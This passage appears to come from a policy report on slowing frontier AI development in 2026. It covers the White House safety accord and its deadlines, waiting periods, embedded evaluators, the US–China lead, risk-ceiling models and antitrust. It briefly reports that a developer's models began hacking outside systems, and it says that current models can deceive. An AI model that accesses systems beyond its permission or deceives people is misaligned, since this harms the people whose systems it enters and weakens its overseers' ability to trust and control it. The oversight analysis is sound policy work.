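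Internal teams also depend on managers who listen to them. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have acted on those warnings.

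The accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump opposes federal legislation on the subject, and Congress is deadlocked. The accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

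The government did follow up. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October that Clayton would lead a new AI task force. The task force met the six companies and got them to accept dates, which the White House published on 3 December.

| What each company has promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
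| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on time and still have no audit results a year later.

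Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the Call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which had signed the accord, didn't sign the Call, and neither did the American or Chinese government. The alerts therefore may not cover Google, one of the three leading developers.

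### The proposals of 30 November

Altman and Brockman's proposal came out on the same day as Amodei's. OpenAI argues that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week before these proposals, Pachocki had suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), but Kaplan considers it too easy to game.

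OpenAI calls its proposal a starting point for shared standards, so it binds no one until other developers agree. Someone would also have to check each company's measurements.

Amodei proposed legislation instead of an agreement between companies. Under his outline, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to let evaluators work inside it. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

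Amodei's outline would slow progress most directly through a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

No such law exists, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods that start in January 2027 and apply to every model improvement. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used.

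| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The second milestone is delayed more than the first, probably because the waits add up over several generations of models. Lifland also finds that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The length of a pause is therefore a poor guide to how much it slows a developer down.

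### How near-equality helps and hinders

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to move at the same pace, none of them would give up a large lead. A waiting period would leave the gaps between them roughly as they are.

A ceiling on capability, by contrast, would make the leader wait while the others caught up, because the leader would reach it first. A company with a one-month lead would give up a month's advantage, while one with a two-year lead would give up two years' and would probably refuse. OpenAI's proposal is therefore easier for near-equals to accept than for a company far ahead.

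The same closeness makes cheating more rewarding. The frontier rises by about 14 ECI points a year. Suppose Alder and Birch are level and agree to move at half that speed, but Alder secretly works at full speed for three months. Alder gains about 1.75 points on Birch, which is more than the 0.7-point margin by which GPT-5.2 Pro took first place from Gemini 3 Pro. If Birch had started 8 points ahead, Alder would have had to cheat for nearly 14 months to draw level, and someone would probably have noticed.

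Birch can work this out too. Even if Alder is honest, Birch may speed up because it suspects that Alder has done so, and it won't be able to tell from public models until months later.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, are meant to catch a breach while it is happening. If Alder uses a new model for research during the waiting period, an evaluator there can see this and report it. Birch then learns of the breach without seeing Alder's methods or model.

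Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. He compares it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Unlike the accord's auditors, they would also judge whether the company's controls are adequate.

A bank can't remove its supervisors, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can end their access, perhaps just when they find something serious. Evaluators can report a breach but can't stop it themselves. Legislation of the kind Amodei wants would prevent companies from ending evaluators' access, but a small team may still struggle to follow the work of thousands of employees and a much larger number of AI agents.

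Anthropic has partly carried out its commitment. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that it had begun working with embedded evaluators since September. That is a real start within eleven weeks, but it doesn't show that the evaluators already have the continuing, employee-like access he promised. Anthropic also can't solve the verification problem alone, because evaluators at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI that Anthropic is keeping its word but can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing.

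### How much slowing a national lead allows

Even an agreement that every American developer kept would not slow Chinese developers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If Chinese developers keep advancing at the frontier's normal pace, they will catch up in a time equal to the lead divided by the fraction by which the Americans cut their speed.

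| Speed of American developers | China draws level, 4-month lead | China draws level, 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 16 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 16 months | 32 months |
| Nine-tenths speed | 40 months | 80 months |

In every row, the Americans have given up progress equal to their lead by the time China catches up, which is four months' worth with the shorter lead and eight with the longer one. A lead in effect gives a country a fixed amount of delay, which it can use all at once or spread over years. A 60- to 90-day waiting period would use much of it. Lifland's estimate of 3.5 to 5 months is about equal to a four-month lead and about half of an eight-month one.

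The leader may be able to slow down by more than this without being overtaken, because followers learn from the leader. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the leading country stopped advancing, its rival would need about a year to catch up. That implies that the rival would advance at only one-third to two-thirds of the leader's normal pace. If China never exceeded that pace, American developers could slow to two-thirds of their normal speed indefinitely and stay ahead. But American companies that slowed down would still release models that Chinese developers could copy. Chinese developers could also speed up by stealing a model's weights or obtaining more chips. Amodei wants to keep American controls on exports to China while seeking an agreement on safety.

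A deal with China would remove most of this constraint, but the signs are mixed. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for joint safety work.

### A year or two, or many years

How long a slowdown needs to be depends on what safety researchers could achieve in that time. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in any significant way. Today's models do both, so researchers can learn from their failures. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

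Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland would have American developers pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the developers would resume research but proceed as slowly as they could without losing to China.

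Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes this to mean that a slowdown within the United States could be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright.

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable. If an extra year cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 20%, the risk would be much lower, as Amodei says, but still far too high, as Lifland says. By Amodei's own figures, a purely American slowdown of one or two years would also outlast the lead of four to eight months, unless the rival falls behind when it has less to copy or export controls are strengthened. Otherwise, he needs the agreement with China that forms his third step.

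### Risk ceilings and deadlines

Gan models a regulator who promises that the chance of catastrophe will never exceed roughly 1% a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up. As in the model of three racing companies, development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

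Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. Development can last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes.

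A shorter lead makes this harder. The same division gives the minimum for other deadlines.

| Delay allowed | Longest possible development | Minimum productivity of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 months | 57% of the assumed value |
| 8 months | 26 months | 66% |
| 4 months | 22 months | 78% |

A company also needs computing power to build the model, so the true requirement is higher. Gan finds a policy that works once productivity is about 21% above the minimum for a 12-month delay. The company first puts everything into safety research, then does the same development it would have done at full speed. Because its computing power doubles every six months, it needs only an eighth of its chips for capability research if it starts a year late, instead of half, and can keep the rest on safety.

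If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years, and no company with close rivals would volunteer for that. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another version of the policy needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start and reduces customers' loss to 4.1% over five years.

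All these numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. China is also only a fixed deadline in the model, so it can't react to anything. The useful result is the link between the two promises. Amodei is optimistic about a short delay and Lifland is pessimistic largely because they make different guesses about how productive safety research is, and a regulator would have to choose its rules before learning which guess was right.

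A ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe would also be difficult to enforce, because nobody can measure that chance reliably. Even a company that obeyed a 1% ceiling could run a total risk of about 26% over 30 months. Lifland prefers a limit on the share of computing power that goes into capability research, which is easier to check. But under this limit, the regulator would know roughly how long the delay would be and would have to accept whatever risk remained.

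### Competition law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce output, fix prices or divide up a market. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to improve their models more slowly could look like a reduction in output, since customers would wait longer for better products. If the companies exchanged training plans to prove they were complying, they would also be sharing commercially sensitive information.

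Felstead lists an agreement to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold as one kind of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risk. To allow such cooperation, Felstead suggests that Congress create safe harbours, which protect companies from antitrust claims if they meet stated conditions. Existing laws on joint research and information sharing could serve as models. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidance. Their earlier guidelines, in force until 2024, recognised that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers.

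Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, which helps explain why his second essay turned to legislation. If a law imposes the same waiting period on everyone, a company that obeys it hasn't made a deal with its competitors. A company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic has with its 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a company was complying without passing its plans to a rival.

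The White House accord avoids most of the antitrust problem because each signatory agreed mainly to supervise itself. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is easier to defend than a joint limit on progress. If they used those meetings to discuss how fast to develop AI, the president's approval alone would not protect them, because states and private companies can also bring antitrust cases.

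### Whether joint limits protect the leaders

A limit can be legal and still favour the companies that helped design it. Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or steering regulation to serve its own interests. They can cite Amodei's September essay, in which he writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the same waiting period applied to every developer, Meta and SpaceXAI would find it harder to catch up. Smaller companies would also have to pay for risk assessments, auditors and evaluators out of much lower revenue.

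One reply is that the limits need not apply to everyone. Amodei's waiting period covers only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer a year behind could therefore use its newest model for research immediately, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to wait. A ceiling on capability would help followers even more, because the leaders would have to stop there while followers caught up. Since either rule would slow the leaders most, it would be a poor way to protect them.

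That reply is weaker for audits and evaluators, because their cost doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's sales. A law could exempt developers well behind the frontier, but it would have to cover them before they caught up. xAI received a failing grade for safety, and a month later its Grok 4.6 matched a leading OpenAI model on one index. An exemption that took a year to expire could therefore miss the companies that most needed watching.
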